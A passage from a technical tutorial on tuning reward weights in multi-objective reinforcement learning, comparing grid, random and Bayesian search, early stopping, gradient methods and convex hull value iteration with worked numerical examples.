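The guarantee works because the weighted return of the best policy changes smoothly with the weights. However, the best policy's return on a single objective can jump at the critical weights. Moving from s = 0.54 to s = 0.55 raises the best weighted return only from 6.38 to 6.40, but raises the best policy's safety return from 5 to 10. At s = 0.55, B has a regret of just 0.05 but still fails a requirement that the safety return be at least 6.

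Even a fine grid can miss the policy the designer wants. Suppose the agent has a fifth policy, E = (4, 8.4), and the designer wants a single policy with safety of at least 8 and as much task return as possible. E is the best choice, because the only other policy that is safe enough, D, has half its task return. E's weighted return is 4 + 4.4s, which is higher than B's only above s = 0.541 and higher than D's only below s = 0.556. A grid with a step of 0.02 has points at 0.54 and 0.56, so all 51 runs miss E and the designer ends up with D. The regret from missing E is nevertheless less than 0.04 at any weight.

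The guarantee is therefore useful to someone like the transport operator, whose weights are real prices, so that a small loss of weighted return is a small loss of money. It does not help a designer who adjusts weights until a policy crosses a threshold. A finer grid has smaller gaps, but the designer cannot know how fine it must be without knowing how narrow the acceptable interval is.

### The number of random draws

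Random search needs a different kind of assumption. Let v be the share of the weight space in which training produces an acceptable policy. One random draw misses that region with probability 1 − v, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. To keep the chance of total failure down to δ, the designer needs:

n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − v)

For v = 5% and δ = 5%, this is 58.4, so 59 runs give a 95% chance of at least one success. When v is small, the same confidence takes about 3/v runs. If the designer in the four-policy example wants B, the acceptable interval is from 2/7 to 6/11, or 26% of the range of s, so 10 runs are enough. E's interval covers only 1.5% of the range, so finding E takes 199 runs.

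The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a designer with eight objectives and an acceptable region of 5% needs the same 59 runs as one with two. But v usually shrinks as requirements are added, and nobody knows it in advance. In the navigation grids, two of 49 vectors succeeded, which suggests a v of about 4%. Random search would then need 72 runs. With three requirements, all 343 vectors failed. If they had been random draws, this would show with 95% confidence that v is below 0.9%, but because they came from a grid, that figure is only a rough ceiling.

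There may be no weights that satisfy every objective, and then no number of runs will help. This may be why one of two unsuccessful rewards in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* was still inadequate after its weights were adjusted.

The formula can also be used without knowing v. With 95% confidence, the best of 59 random runs ranks among the top 5% of everything the designer could have drawn. In *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, Tempo, Bai and Dabbene derived explicit sample sizes of this kind for engineers who test control systems by random sampling, and these were much smaller than the classical ones. The guarantee covers only rank, so even the top 5% may contain no usable policy, as was the case for the grid's policies in the task with three requirements.

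The value of v depends on the distribution from which the designer draws. Suppose the designer searches over λ instead of s, and B is optimal when λ is between 0.4 and 1.2. If the designer draws λ uniformly between 0 and 10, v is 8% and the search needs 36 runs. Drawing λ uniformly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10 raises v to 24% and cuts the number of runs to 11. A logarithmic scale is a sensible default when the designer doesn't know the right order of magnitude for λ.

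When weights must sum to one, drawing d numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and dividing each by their total produces too many vectors near equal weights. Replacing each number with its negative logarithm before computing the total and dividing spreads the vectors evenly.

### When a few weights matter and when all of them do

Random search became a standard alternative to grid search after *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) compared the two on neural network settings such as the learning rate. An earlier study had tuned networks for eight image-classification problems with grids that averaged 100 trials. Bergstra and Bengio chose values for the same seven settings at random and matched or beat those grids with 8 trials.

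They attribute this to a few settings determining most of the result. A grid of nine trials over two settings tests only three values of each. If one setting has no effect, six of the nine trials repeat earlier results. Nine random trials test nine different values of the setting that matters. A statistical analysis of the neural-network results found that between one and four of the seven settings mattered, depending on the problem. The learning rate always mattered, but which others mattered varied, so no single small grid would have suited all eight problems.

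Some reward weights are unimportant too. In one of Petrowski and Gašić's environments, the best agent with no direct weight on finding food collected 2,310.6 units on average. Raising that weight to 0.7 with everything else unchanged produced exactly the same average and spread. The agent's other reward terms evidently provided enough guidance. A weight on a rule that the agent would obey anyway, like the Craftax rule against killing distant creatures, is also unimportant.

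Suppose there are eight weights, each with its own range, and success depends on only two of them, each of which must fall within a particular 30% of its range. Each random run has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% chance of success, so 32 runs give a 95% chance of at least one success, whichever two weights matter. A grid needs four values per weight to be sure of hitting every 30% interval, which makes 4⁸ = 65,536 runs, with only 16 different combinations of the two important weights among them.

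The advantage disappears when every weight must fall within 30% of its range:

| Weights, all of which matter | Acceptable share | Random runs for a 95% chance | Grid runs, four values per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 110 | 64 |
| 8 | 0.0066% | about 45,700 | 65,536 |

For three weights, grid search needs fewer runs than random search, and it is certain to succeed if the acceptable region is a box of the assumed size. For eight weights, neither method is practical. Agents with several safety requirements will probably be closer to the cases in this table than to the image classifiers, because the weight on a requirement matters whenever that requirement conflicts with the task. If the weight is too low, the policy violates the requirement, and if it is too high, the policy does the task badly.

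Bergstra and Bengio also found limits to random search in a harder case, tuning a deep belief network (an early type of deep neural network) with up to 32 settings. An expert had combined manual tuning with small grids and used 41 trials on average. With 128 trials, random search found a better network than the expert on one of eight problems, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. The expert could use earlier results to choose each new trial, whereas random search ignores them.

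The designer can also stop a random search at any point, add runs when more machines become free, or ignore a run that crashes, and the completed runs still form a valid random sample. A grid search that stops halfway may leave an entire region untested.

### Spreading the points more evenly

Random draws leave clusters and holes. Low-discrepancy sequences, such as the Sobol sequence, are lists of points designed to avoid both and to stay evenly spread even when only a few of the weights matter. Latin hypercube sampling has a similar aim. It divides each weight's range into as many slices as there are runs and puts one run in each slice.

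Bergstra and Bengio compared these methods by simulating searches for a hidden target that occupied 1% of a space with three or five dimensions. Random search finds the target within n trials with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 trials and 95% for 300. The Sobol sequence consistently did a few percentage points better, mostly between 100 and 300 trials, while Latin hypercube sampling did no better than random search. When the target was a cube, a few grids did best but most did worst. No grid was competitive when the target was long and thin.

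For up to about five weights, the Sobol sequence is a small improvement over random search and requires no extra training. With many weights and few runs, it should perform about the same. Its points also depend on one another, so a missing run can harm the search more, and the formula for random draws no longer applies exactly.

### Why the winner of a large search looks better than it is

More runs also make it more likely that some policy will pass a safety test by luck. Suppose a search produces 343 policies that all break a rule in 2% of episodes, and the designer tests each one on 100 episodes. Each policy has a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, chance of passing without a violation. About 45 would therefore pass, and the designer would choose among them, wrongly believing that they obey the rule. Longer tests make this mistake very unlikely. Over 1,000 episodes, the number Roy and colleagues used in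 their evaluations, a policy with the same violation rate has about a two in a billion chance of passing.

The same thing happens to average returns. If 343 policies are equally good and each measured average has some random error, the highest of the 343 averages will overstate the true value by about 2.9 standard errors (the typical size of the error). A designer who reports the best policy's score from the search will probably see a lower score after deployment.

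Bergstra and Bengio warn that with a small validation set, the uncertainty over which model is best can exceed the uncertainty in any one model's score. They therefore estimate each trial's probability of being the best by simulating new validation scores and counting how often it comes first. They then average the trials' scores on separate test data, weighted by those probabilities. This estimates the quality of the search more fairly, but a designer who must deploy one policy still has to test that policy.

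### How many test episodes a claim needs

Suppose the designer wants to show that a policy breaks a rule in less than 1% of episodes. If its true rate were 1% or more, the chance of N clean episodes in a row would be at most 0.99^N, which is below e^(−0.01N). For a violation rate η and an allowed chance of error δ, the test is therefore long enough when:

N ≥ (1/η) × ln(1/δ)

With η = 1% and δ = 5%, the result is 300 episodes, one more than the exact calculation gives. This number applies to a policy the designer chose before the test began. If the designer tests 343 policies and picks one because it passed, each of them had a chance to pass by luck.

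The union bound deals with this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. If each of 343 bad policies has at most a δ/343 chance of passing, the chance that any of them passes is at most δ. The requirement becomes:

N ≥ (1/η) × ln(343/δ)

This gives 884 clean episodes for every candidate. The guarantee then covers whichever passing policy the designer picks, for whatever reason. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013) set up the problem this way for control engineering in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*. They define failure as any candidate passing the test while violating the requirement too often. All candidates can face the same test conditions, so the designer doesn't need to generate new ones for each policy.

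The number of episodes needed per policy grows only logarithmically with the number of policies, so even the 19,448 policies of the eight-objective grid would need at most 1,288 episodes each. The total is still large, since 343 policies at 884 episodes each require about 303,000 episodes.

Choosing and testing the policy separately requires fewer episodes. The designer uses the search results to pick one policy, freezes it and runs 300 new episodes. Because these episodes played no part in the choice, the policy counts as fixed in advance, and the smaller number is valid.

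A designer whose chosen policy fails may move on to the runner-up, but each retry is another chance to pass by luck. A designer who decides beforehand to try at most five policies needs 461 clean episodes for each. Without a fixed limit, the designer has to divide the allowed error over an endless series of attempts, for instance in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The first policy then needs 350 clean episodes, the second 488 and the tenth 810. Alamo and colleagues study sequential designs of this type, in which the number of test samples grows only mildly from one candidate to the next.

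A test that permits no violations also rejects many good policies. One that breaks the rule in 0.2% of episodes, well within the limit of 1%, gets through 300 clean episodes only 55% of the time. Alamo and colleagues therefore allow a number of violations, m, and prove that the test remains valid if:

N ≥ (1/η) × (m + ln(1/δ) + √(2m × ln(1/δ)))

Allowing five violations lengthens the test from 300 to 1,347 episodes, and the same policy then passes 94% of the time. Test episodes usually take much less compute than training runs, so the longer test is often the better choice. The designer must choose m before seeing the results.

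These figures hold if the test episodes are independent and come from the same conditions as deployment. They apply to one trained policy, not to the weights that produced it. Training again with the same weights and a new seed produces a different policy, which needs its own test. If five new seeds all produce acceptable policies, the designer can be 95% confident only that the weights work for more than 55% of seeds. Raising that figure to 90% would take 29 successes in a row.

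## Bayesian optimisation and other searches that learn from earlier runs

Grid search and random search do not use the results of earlier runs to choose the next weight vector. A designer tuning by hand does, and might try a higher safety weight after seeing a policy that ignores safety. Bayesian optimisation automates this kind of inference. It fits a surrogate model, a statistical model that is quick to evaluate and predicts a run's score on the outer criterion from its weights, and uses the predictions to choose the next run. In its basic form, each choice has to wait for the previous result, so 50 one-hour runs take 50 hours however many machines the designer has.

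### One update in numbers

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives every weight vector an estimated score and a standard deviation. It treats the unknown scores as jointly normally distributed, and a kernel function sets how strongly the scores at two weight vectors correlate. The squared exponential kernel, a common choice, sets the correlation to exp(−distance²/(2ℓ²)), where the length scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which scores stay similar.

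Suppose the designer in the four-policy example wants the highest task return with a safety return of at least 5. One possible outer criterion is the task return minus 2 points for every unit of missing safety, which gives A a score of 0, B 8, C 4 and D 2. Before any runs, let the surrogate's estimate be 4 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 4. The length scale is 0.2, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4. The first two runs, at safety weights of s = 0.1 and s = 0.9, produce A and D. The surrogate's predictions at any other s are then:

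estimate = 4 + **k**ᵀ(**K** + 0.01**I**)⁻¹**y**

variance = 16 × (1 − **k**ᵀ(**K** + 0.01**I**)⁻¹**k**)

Here **k** contains the correlations between s and the finished runs, **K** contains the correlations among the finished runs, **I** is the identity matrix, and **y** contains each score minus 4. The 0.01 is the noise variance, 0.16, divided by the prior variance, 16.

The point s = 0.5 is two length scales from each run, so both correlations are e⁻² = 0.135. The finished runs are too far apart to affect each other, so the estimate is 4 + 0.135 × (−4)/1.01 + 0.135 × (−2)/1.01 = 3.2. The standard deviation falls only from 4 to 3.9.

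An acquisition rule uses the estimate and its standard deviation to choose the next weight. The upper confidence bound adds a multiple of the standard deviation, here two, to the estimate and selects the weight with the highest total. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a new run would beat the best score so far. For an estimate μ, standard deviation σ and best score b, it equals (μ − b)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard normal variable.

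| Safety weight s | Estimate | Standard deviation | Upper confidence bound | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 11.0 | 2.24 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 9.1 | 1.69 |

If the candidates are 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, both rules select s = 0.5. Training with s = 0.5 produces B, so the search finds the best policy on its third run, whereas three random draws would find it 59% of the time. The new score of 8 raises the estimate at s = 0.6 from 3.2 to 7.3 and cuts the standard deviation there from 3.8 to 1.7. Both rules then select s = 0.6 for the fourth run, because a score above 8 is still possible under the model.

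### What the regret bound promises

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved the first general bounds on how quickly such a search improves. They analysed the upper-confidence-bound rule, which they called GP-UCB. Their bounds concern cumulative regret, the total shortfall of all T runs from the best possible score. In this case regret is measured on the outer criterion and not on the weighted return. For a finite list of n candidate weights, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

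cumulative regret ≤ √(C × T × β × γ)

The constant C is 8/ln(1 + 1/σ²), where σ² is the noise variance in units where the prior variance is 1. The rule adds √β standard deviations, where β = 2 ln(nT²π²/6δ) grows slowly with the number of runs. γ is the most information that any T runs could provide about the unknown function, and it depends on the kernel. Dividing the bound by T gives a limit on the average regret, which also applies to the best run because the best run is at least as good as the average.

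The guarantee is very weak for a small budget. With the 11 candidates above, 100 runs and 95% confidence, the bound would only ensure that the best run is within 6.2 points of the optimum, even if γ had its smallest possible value. The four policies score between 0 and 8 on this criterion, and the designer could have tried all 11 weights in 11 runs. The theorem is more useful for showing that average regret eventually goes to zero, and how fast.

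The theorem's constants are also conservative in practice. At the third run, its value of β would have meant adding 4.0 standard deviations instead of two. Srinivas and colleagues got better results when they divided β by five, which would reduce the 4.0 to 1.8. In their tests on temperature-sensor data, GP-UCB and expected improvement performed about equally well.

For a continuous range of weights, the bound with a squared exponential kernel grows like √(T(ln T)^(d+1)), where d is the number of free weights. Srinivas and colleagues call this a weak dependence on dimension, because d appears only in the exponent of a logarithm. That is fair for very large T, but few designers can do more than a few hundred runs. The table shows how many runs it takes for the average regret implied by this formula to fall below 1 and stay there. It leaves out all constants, so only the comparison between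 rows is meaningful.

| Objectives | Free weights | Runs before √((ln T)^(d+1)/T) stays below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Always below 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 94 |
| 5 | 4 | About 330,000 |
| 8 | 7 | About 200 billion |

Later work has tightened the rate. Iwazaki (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, observed that GP-UCB's runs gather around the best point, so they provide much less information than the worst case allows for. This lowers the bound for the squared exponential kernel to √T × ln T in any dimension. For the Matérn family, which permits rougher functions and has a smoothness parameter ν, the bound becomes roughly √T if 2ν + d ≤ ν². The popular choice ν = 5/2 meets this condition only with a single free weight. *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) relaxes the condition to ν > 2, which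 ν = 5/2 meets in any fixed dimension. However, Iwazaki warns that the hidden constants still depend on d, so the new bounds do not show that a search over many weights now needs few runs.

All these results rest on assumptions that a search over reward weights may not satisfy:

- **Known kernel.** The designer must know the kernel, including its length scale, before the search. In practice software estimates the length scale from the finished runs, of which there are few at the start.
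- **Smooth function.** The true scores must look like a typical draw from the Gaussian process. For a continuous range of weights, the theorem also limits how steep the draws can be. This holds for the squared exponential kernel and for Matérn kernels with ν > 2.
- **Well-behaved noise.** The noise must be independent between runs and normally distributed with a known variance.

Srinivas and colleagues also prove a version for a fixed function that is smooth in a stricter sense, with any bounded noise that averages zero. This bound is weaker, growing with γ√T instead of √(γT), as *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) summarises. Noise makes a large difference to the rates. *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret* (2025) shows that without noise, GP-UCB's total regret under the squared exponential kernel stays below a constant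 however long the search runs, but training with random seeds is rarely close to noise-free.

### Critical weights break the smoothness assumption

In the fourth run of the example, the surrogate's estimate is far off because the function is not smooth. The estimate at s = 0.6 was 7.3, but training returns D, with a score of 2, because the critical weight of 6/11 (0.545) lies between 0.5 and 0.6. Under the surrogate, a score that low had a probability of about one in 800.

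One such surprise also distorts the predictions elsewhere. A smooth curve that drops from 8 to 2 within half a length scale must already have been falling steeply, so the estimate at s = 0.4 rises to 10.5, higher than any of the four policies can score. The search tries s = 0.4 next and gets B again. That mistake wastes one run, but a problem with many weights has many such sudden drops.

The true score is a step function of s, and neither version of the theorem covers functions with jumps. The noise assumption also fails near a critical weight. If some seeds produce B and others D, the scores cluster around 8 and 2 instead of forming a bell curve around their average.

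In practice, training often smooths the steps because learning stops short of the optimum or the reward includes an entropy bonus, but the surface can still be rough. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics*, trained policies for about 100 random weight vectors on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot with three objectives. Interpolating between the results gave a surface with many peaks, though some of them may reflect differences between seeds.

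Several remedies give the surrogate an easier function to learn. The simplest is to model each objective's return separately and compute the outer criterion from the predictions. As s rises in the four-policy example, the safety return goes from 0 to 5 to 10 and the task return from 10 to 8 to 2. Both returns still jump, but each moves in only one direction, whereas the combined score rises and then falls. Modelling the returns separately also lets the designer change the safety threshold from 5 to 6 and reuse every finished run.

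With separate models, the search can estimate the probability that a candidate meets the requirement and multiply it by the expected improvement in task return. Suppose the requirement is a safety score of at least 5. One weight has an expected improvement of 3, but its predicted safety is 3 with a standard deviation of 1, so it has only a 2% chance of meeting the requirement and the product is 0.07. Another weight has an expected improvement of 1.5 and a predicted safety of 6 with a standard deviation of 2. Its chance is 69% and its product is 1.04, so the search chooses the second weight.

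A third remedy is a trust region, a box around the best weights found so far. The search fits its surrogate inside the box, enlarges the box after several improvements in a row and shrinks it after several failures. A small box contains fewer cliffs, so a smooth surrogate fits better there. The search may settle on a local peak, so implementations usually restart from new points when the box becomes very small.

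Another approach is to predict the best weighted return, which changes continuously with the weights. In *Predicting optimal value functions by interpolating reward functions*, Kusari and How (2019) trained a Gaussian process on a maze-like grid world, using six per-step rewards from 0 to −0.5. Its mean squared error was below 0.001 at four values between these, but rose to 0.05 at −0.6, outside the training range.

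Kusari and How claim to prove that the optimal value varies smoothly, but their argument shows only that there is a limit to how fast it can change. In the four-policy example, the best weighted return has a corner at s = 6/11, where its slope changes abruptly from −3 to 8. Corners are much less of a problem for a surrogate than sudden jumps in value. However, a designer cannot tell from a good prediction of the weighted return whether the policy is safe enough, and the grid's regret guarantee has the same limitation.

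### The dispute over high dimensions

Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, argued that Bayesian optimisation struggles with many inputs mostly because of a poor default. They kept the standard algorithm but changed its prior to favour longer length scales in higher dimensions. On several real-world test problems, this clearly outperformed specialised methods that assume some simplifying structure. Researchers had developed many such methods, having long believed that Bayesian optimisation fails when there are many inputs.

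The change helps because random points lie farther apart when there are more inputs. If each of D inputs ranges from 0 to 1, the mean squared distance between two random points is D/6. With a length scale of 0.5, two points that far apart have a correlation of 0.72 for one input, 0.07 for eight and 0.001 for 20. With 20 inputs, the finished runs therefore provide almost no information about nearly every untested point. Multiplying the length scale by √D keeps the correlation at 0.72 for any number of inputs.

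Later work has supported the diagnosis but not settled the matter. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) found that if the software starts with an unsuitable length scale, the gradients it uses to improve the fit can vanish, so it never corrects the mistake. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) went further and proposed a modified linear kernel, which is about the smoothest model that can still vary. *BO-Arena* (2026) calls the rescaled length scale arguably the simplest solution so far, and describes its success as striking because the algorithm is almost unchanged since the 1970s.

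A designer with three to nine reward weights can follow the practical advice to use length scales that grow with √D. Linear models need more care because the predicted optimum of an ordinary linear surrogate is always at a corner of the weight space, but B is optimal only in the middle. Longer length scales make the surrogate even smoother, so they don't solve the problem of abrupt changes at critical weights.

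### Searching for several policies at once

A designer who has not yet chosen an outer criterion can search for a varied set of good policies instead. The hypervolume measures such a set by the size of the region of return vectors that lie above a reference point and that at least one policy in the set matches or beats on every objective. With two objectives, the hypervolume is an area.

With a reference point of (0, 0), A = (10, 0) covers no area and D = (2, 10) covers 20. Adding B = (8, 5) extends the region by 6 × 5 = 30, for a total of 50. Adding C = (4, 7) then contributes 2 × 2 = 4. Finding C therefore increases the hypervolume, although no weights select it. A's contribution depends on the reference point. A adds nothing here, but with a reference point of (0, −2) it would add 4 to a set containing B and D.

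The search can use expected hypervolume gain as its acquisition rule. For each candidate weight, it averages the gain over the surrogates' predicted distribution of return vectors. If the set contains A and D, a weight with equal chances of producing B or D has an expected gain of 15. The rule spreads the runs across different trade-offs, and the designer chooses a policy at the end.

### Stopping unpromising runs early

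The methods so far require a full training run for each weight vector they try. Successive halving instead starts many short runs and continues only the best. A designer could train 27 weight vectors for a ninth of the full length, continue the best nine to a third of it, and continue the best three to the end. This takes the equivalent of 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 full runs if training restarts at each stage, or 7 if it continues from saved policies, compared with 27 for training every vector fully.

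The saving depends on early scores ranking the weights correctly. An agent trained with a strong safety term may learn to avoid danger long before it learns the task, so its early task score is poor even if its final policy is the best. If the best weight vector has an 80% chance of surviving each of the two cuts, it reaches the last stage only 64% of the time. Hyperband limits this risk by repeating the procedure with different starting lengths, including one round in which every run gets the full length. A designer can check whether early scores are reliable by training policies to full length with about ten weight vectors and comparing their early and final ranks.

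Population-based training takes the same idea further. It trains perhaps 20 agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best, after slightly changing the copies' reward weights. This takes about as much compute as 20 full runs. But copying favours weights that produce quick progress. The winning policy has also learned under a sequence of different weights, so training a new agent with only the last of them may not reproduce it.

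### Good weights depend on the learning algorithm

The most informative experiment on automatic weight search is in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, by Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024). They asked whether a designer should tune the reward weights, the learning algorithm's hyperparameters (such as the learning rate), or both together. They tested the widely used algorithms PPO and SAC on a lunar lander with four reward weights, a four-legged robot and a humanoid robot with three each, and a robot arm wiping a table with seven. The search optimised a simple measure of success, such as the distance walked or the amount of dirt removed.

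Their search method, DEHB, combines HyperBand with differential evolution, which creates new candidates by mixing and altering good earlier ones. It trained candidates at three lengths, each three times the previous one, and scored each on the average of three seeds. A whole search used as many training steps as 133 full runs with PPO or 80 with SAC. The researchers repeated every search five times and retrained each winner with ten new seeds. The median distances for the humanoid robot were:

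| What the search tuned | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (published baseline settings) | 3,273 | 4,196 |
| Reward weights only | 5,284 | 4,464 |
| Hyperparameters only | 4,881 | 4,826 |
| Hyperparameters, with reward weights drawn at random | 5,913 | 5,112 |
| Both | 6,033 | 5,433 |

Tuning the reward weights and hyperparameters together gave the best result with either algorithm. With SAC, tuning the reward weights alone gave most of the improvement, while with PPO the hyperparameters mattered more. The larger search space did not need a larger budget. In most SAC experiments, the joint search matched the best separate search after about a third of its steps.

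The row with random weights is perhaps the most useful for a designer choosing a search method. With SAC, drawing the weights at random reduced the distance by only 2%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.99). The search still kept the best combinations it found, so this amounts to a random search over three weights alongside an evolutionary search over hyperparameters. Evolving the weights as well was significantly better on the humanoid with PPO and on the wiping task, which has seven weights, though the two wiping scores were close, at 136 and 134.

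Joint tuning was not always best. On the four-legged robot with PPO, tuning only the hyperparameters did slightly better than joint tuning, at 8,111 against 8,049. On the lunar lander with PPO, tuning only the reward weights worsened the median landing time to 287, from 273 without tuning.

Dierkes and colleagues also mapped how reward weights and hyperparameters interact in the lunar lander task. For each pair of a weight and a hyperparameter, they tried 100 values of each with ten seeds per combination, a total of 100,000 training runs. The best weight on distance to the landing pad changed greatly with the hyperparameters, and some successful regions ended abruptly. The weight on tilting hardly mattered. The best settings they report for the four-legged robot also differ between algorithms. With PPO, staying healthy and covering distance had equal weights, but with SAC the weight on health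 was only 6% of the weight on distance.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) had already found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that designers can overfit a reward function to one learning algorithm, so that it works well with that algorithm but not with another. A designer who changes the algorithm, its settings or the length of training should therefore treat the old weights as a starting point and test them again. The same applies to published weights that worked well with a different algorithm.

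The wiping task also shows that a reward can diverge from the outer criterion. When Dierkes and colleagues scored the policies on the task's default reward, joint tuning got 127 and hyperparameter tuning got 134, although the jointly tuned policies wiped more dirt. The default reward gave the arm points for staying in contact with the table, so a robot that never quite finished could score higher than one that cleaned quickly.

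A variant of the experiment used the average score minus its standard deviation as the criterion. For the humanoid with SAC, this reduced the variation between episodes from 12% of the mean to 1%, and the distance rose slightly to 6,103. There was no such benefit on the wiping task. A penalty of this kind can favour consistent behaviour with little extra computation, but it does not guarantee that every episode stays within a limit.

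### Following a gradient and jumping when it fails

Bilevel gradient methods adjust the reward weights during training instead of starting a new run for each weight vector. They estimate how a small change in the reward weights would change the trained policy, and how that change would affect the outer criterion. Multiplying the two gives a direction in which to move the reward weights. The calculation assumes that the policy has converged under the current reward weights.

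A gradient-based search also needs a score that responds to small changes in the weights. In the four-policy example, the gradient is zero between critical weights, so a search that starts at s = 0.1 never leaves policy A. Stochastic policies provide some gradient, but it can be small or lead to a poor local maximum.

Xie and colleagues' method, MORSE, addresses this by adding jumps to the gradient search. When progress stalls, MORSE may jump to new weights, and it is more likely to do so the worse the current policy performs. It prefers weights unlike those it has already tried, and it resets the policy so that behaviour learned under the old reward does not interfere with learning under the new one.

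In a preliminary test, the researchers asked an agent to balance a pole on a cart while moving the cart to the right. Over ten trials, the gradient alone achieved 30% success, and adding regular resets raised this to 50%, about as good as the best weights from a grid search. They then tested the outer search without any reinforcement learning on 30 artificial surfaces with two weights, where the best possible score was 1:

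| Search | Surfaces with narrow spikes | Smooth surfaces | Average over all three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Gradient with jumps at fixed intervals | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| MORSE with random jumps | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| MORSE with jumps to novel weights | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Most of the benefit comes from jumping only when the current result is poor. The preference for novel weights adds little on average, and random jumps did better on the smooth surfaces.

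On eight simulated robot tasks with two to nine objectives, MORSE matched the success rates of hand-tuned weights and did better than the gradient alone. In a comparison on three of the tasks, choosing where to jump with Bayesian optimisation gave worse results than the novelty rule. Each MORSE run took less than an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, so the method can require far less computing than dozens of separate runs.

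Success was known to be possible in the tests because the researchers set the thresholds so that policies trained with the hand-tuned weights would usually pass. A designer with a new task has no assurance that any weights will succeed. Xie and colleagues offer no bound on the number of jumps, and they warn that large weight spaces with a small acceptable region remain difficult. Jumping too soon discards promising weights before the policy has adapted to them, a drawback shared with successive halving. MORSE can also make the weights depend on the agent's state, in which case the designer does not get a single weight vector to inspect.

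### Asking a language model for the next weights

A language model can read a training log and suggest which weights to change, much as a human designer would. *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simulated mobile agents that collect data from sensors. The agents had to avoid collisions, stay within borders, reach the sensors in time and save energy. In each iteration, GPT-4o received a summary of the results for five weight vectors and proposed five more.

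When the model first estimated the size of each reward and balanced them, the search needed 0.4 further iterations on average to meet the requirements, compared with 1.2 without this balancing. In the hardest test, the researchers made the energy weight 500 times too large. GPT-4o corrected it in 5.2 iterations on average, and the smaller GPT-4o mini took 8.6. At five weight vectors per iteration, GPT-4o's 5.2 iterations amount to about 26 training runs.

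Dividing the energy weight by five after every failure would correct the factor of 500 in four steps, so the size of the correction is not very impressive. The model's main contribution was to identify from the logs which weight was wrong and in which direction. A surrogate model would have to learn this from the scores, because it has no information about what each reward means. The model's advantage over a surrogate should be largest when the rewards have clear names and a failure has an obvious cause.

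The evidence comes from five repetitions in one environment, and the comparison did not include random search or Bayesian optimisation. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer ones may need fewer iterations. But no theorem limits how many proposals a language model needs or guarantees that it will try the right region. A designer can reduce this risk by reserving part of the budget for random draws, which keep their usual probability of success whatever the model suggests.

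## Computing good policies for every weight at once

An outer criterion is hard to predict because it jumps at critical weights. The best achievable weighted return is easier to predict because its general shape is known before any training. A designer who needs a policy ready for any weights, like the transport operator with daily prices, can use that shape to choose which weights to train with and to tell when no more are needed.

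### What one policy reveals about other weights

In the four-policy example, the best weighted return at each safety weight s lies on the highest of the policies' straight lines. The slope of that line is the policy's safety return minus its task return, which is −10 for A, −3 for B and 8 for D. As s increases, one line can rise above another only if it has a greater slope, so the slope of the best weighted return never decreases. The best weighted return is therefore piecewise linear and convex, meaning that its graph consists of straight pieces and a straight line joining any two points on the graph never passes below it. The same reasoning applies with more objectives, where flat surfaces replace the lines.

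This convex shape lets the designer bound the best possible return at weights that haven't been solved. A trained policy's return vector determines its weighted return at every weight, so the highest weighted return among the trained policies is a lower bound. A straight line joining the best returns at two solved weights is an upper bound for the weights between them, because the best return is convex in the weight. The gap between the bounds is the most that an undiscovered policy could add. If the same policy is optimal at two weights, the gap between them is zero, and that policy is optimal at every weight in between.

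Both bounds require a separate return for each objective, so the designer should record the whole return vector and not only the weighted total.

### Convex hull value iteration

If the agent's environment is small and its transition probabilities are known, a program can compute the whole coverage set in one calculation. The calculation builds on value iteration, a standard planning method for a single reward. Value iteration stores an estimate of the future return for every action in every state, and repeatedly recalculates each estimate as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

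Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, replaced each number with a set of return vectors. Their algorithm, convex hull value iteration, updates a set in three steps:

1. For each possible next state, pool the vectors of all its actions and delete those that no weights make best.
2. Average over the possible next states by combining every vector from one state with every vector from the others, and delete again.
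3. Multiply by the discount factor and add the immediate reward vector.

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state X, where the agent can choose among A, B, C and D, or to state Y, where it can earn (6, 2) or (0, 8). Leave out discounting and the immediate reward. The algorithm first deletes C, which leaves three vectors for X and two for Y. They combine into six averages:

| | (6, 2) in Y | (0, 8) in Y |
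|---|---|---|
| A in X | (8, 1), kept | (5, 4), deleted |
| B in X | (7, 3.5), kept | (4, 6.5), kept |
| D in X | (4, 6), deleted | (1, 9), kept |

The choice in X changes at s = 2/7 and s = 6/11, and the choice in Y changes at s = 1/2. These three critical weights separate the four remaining combinations.

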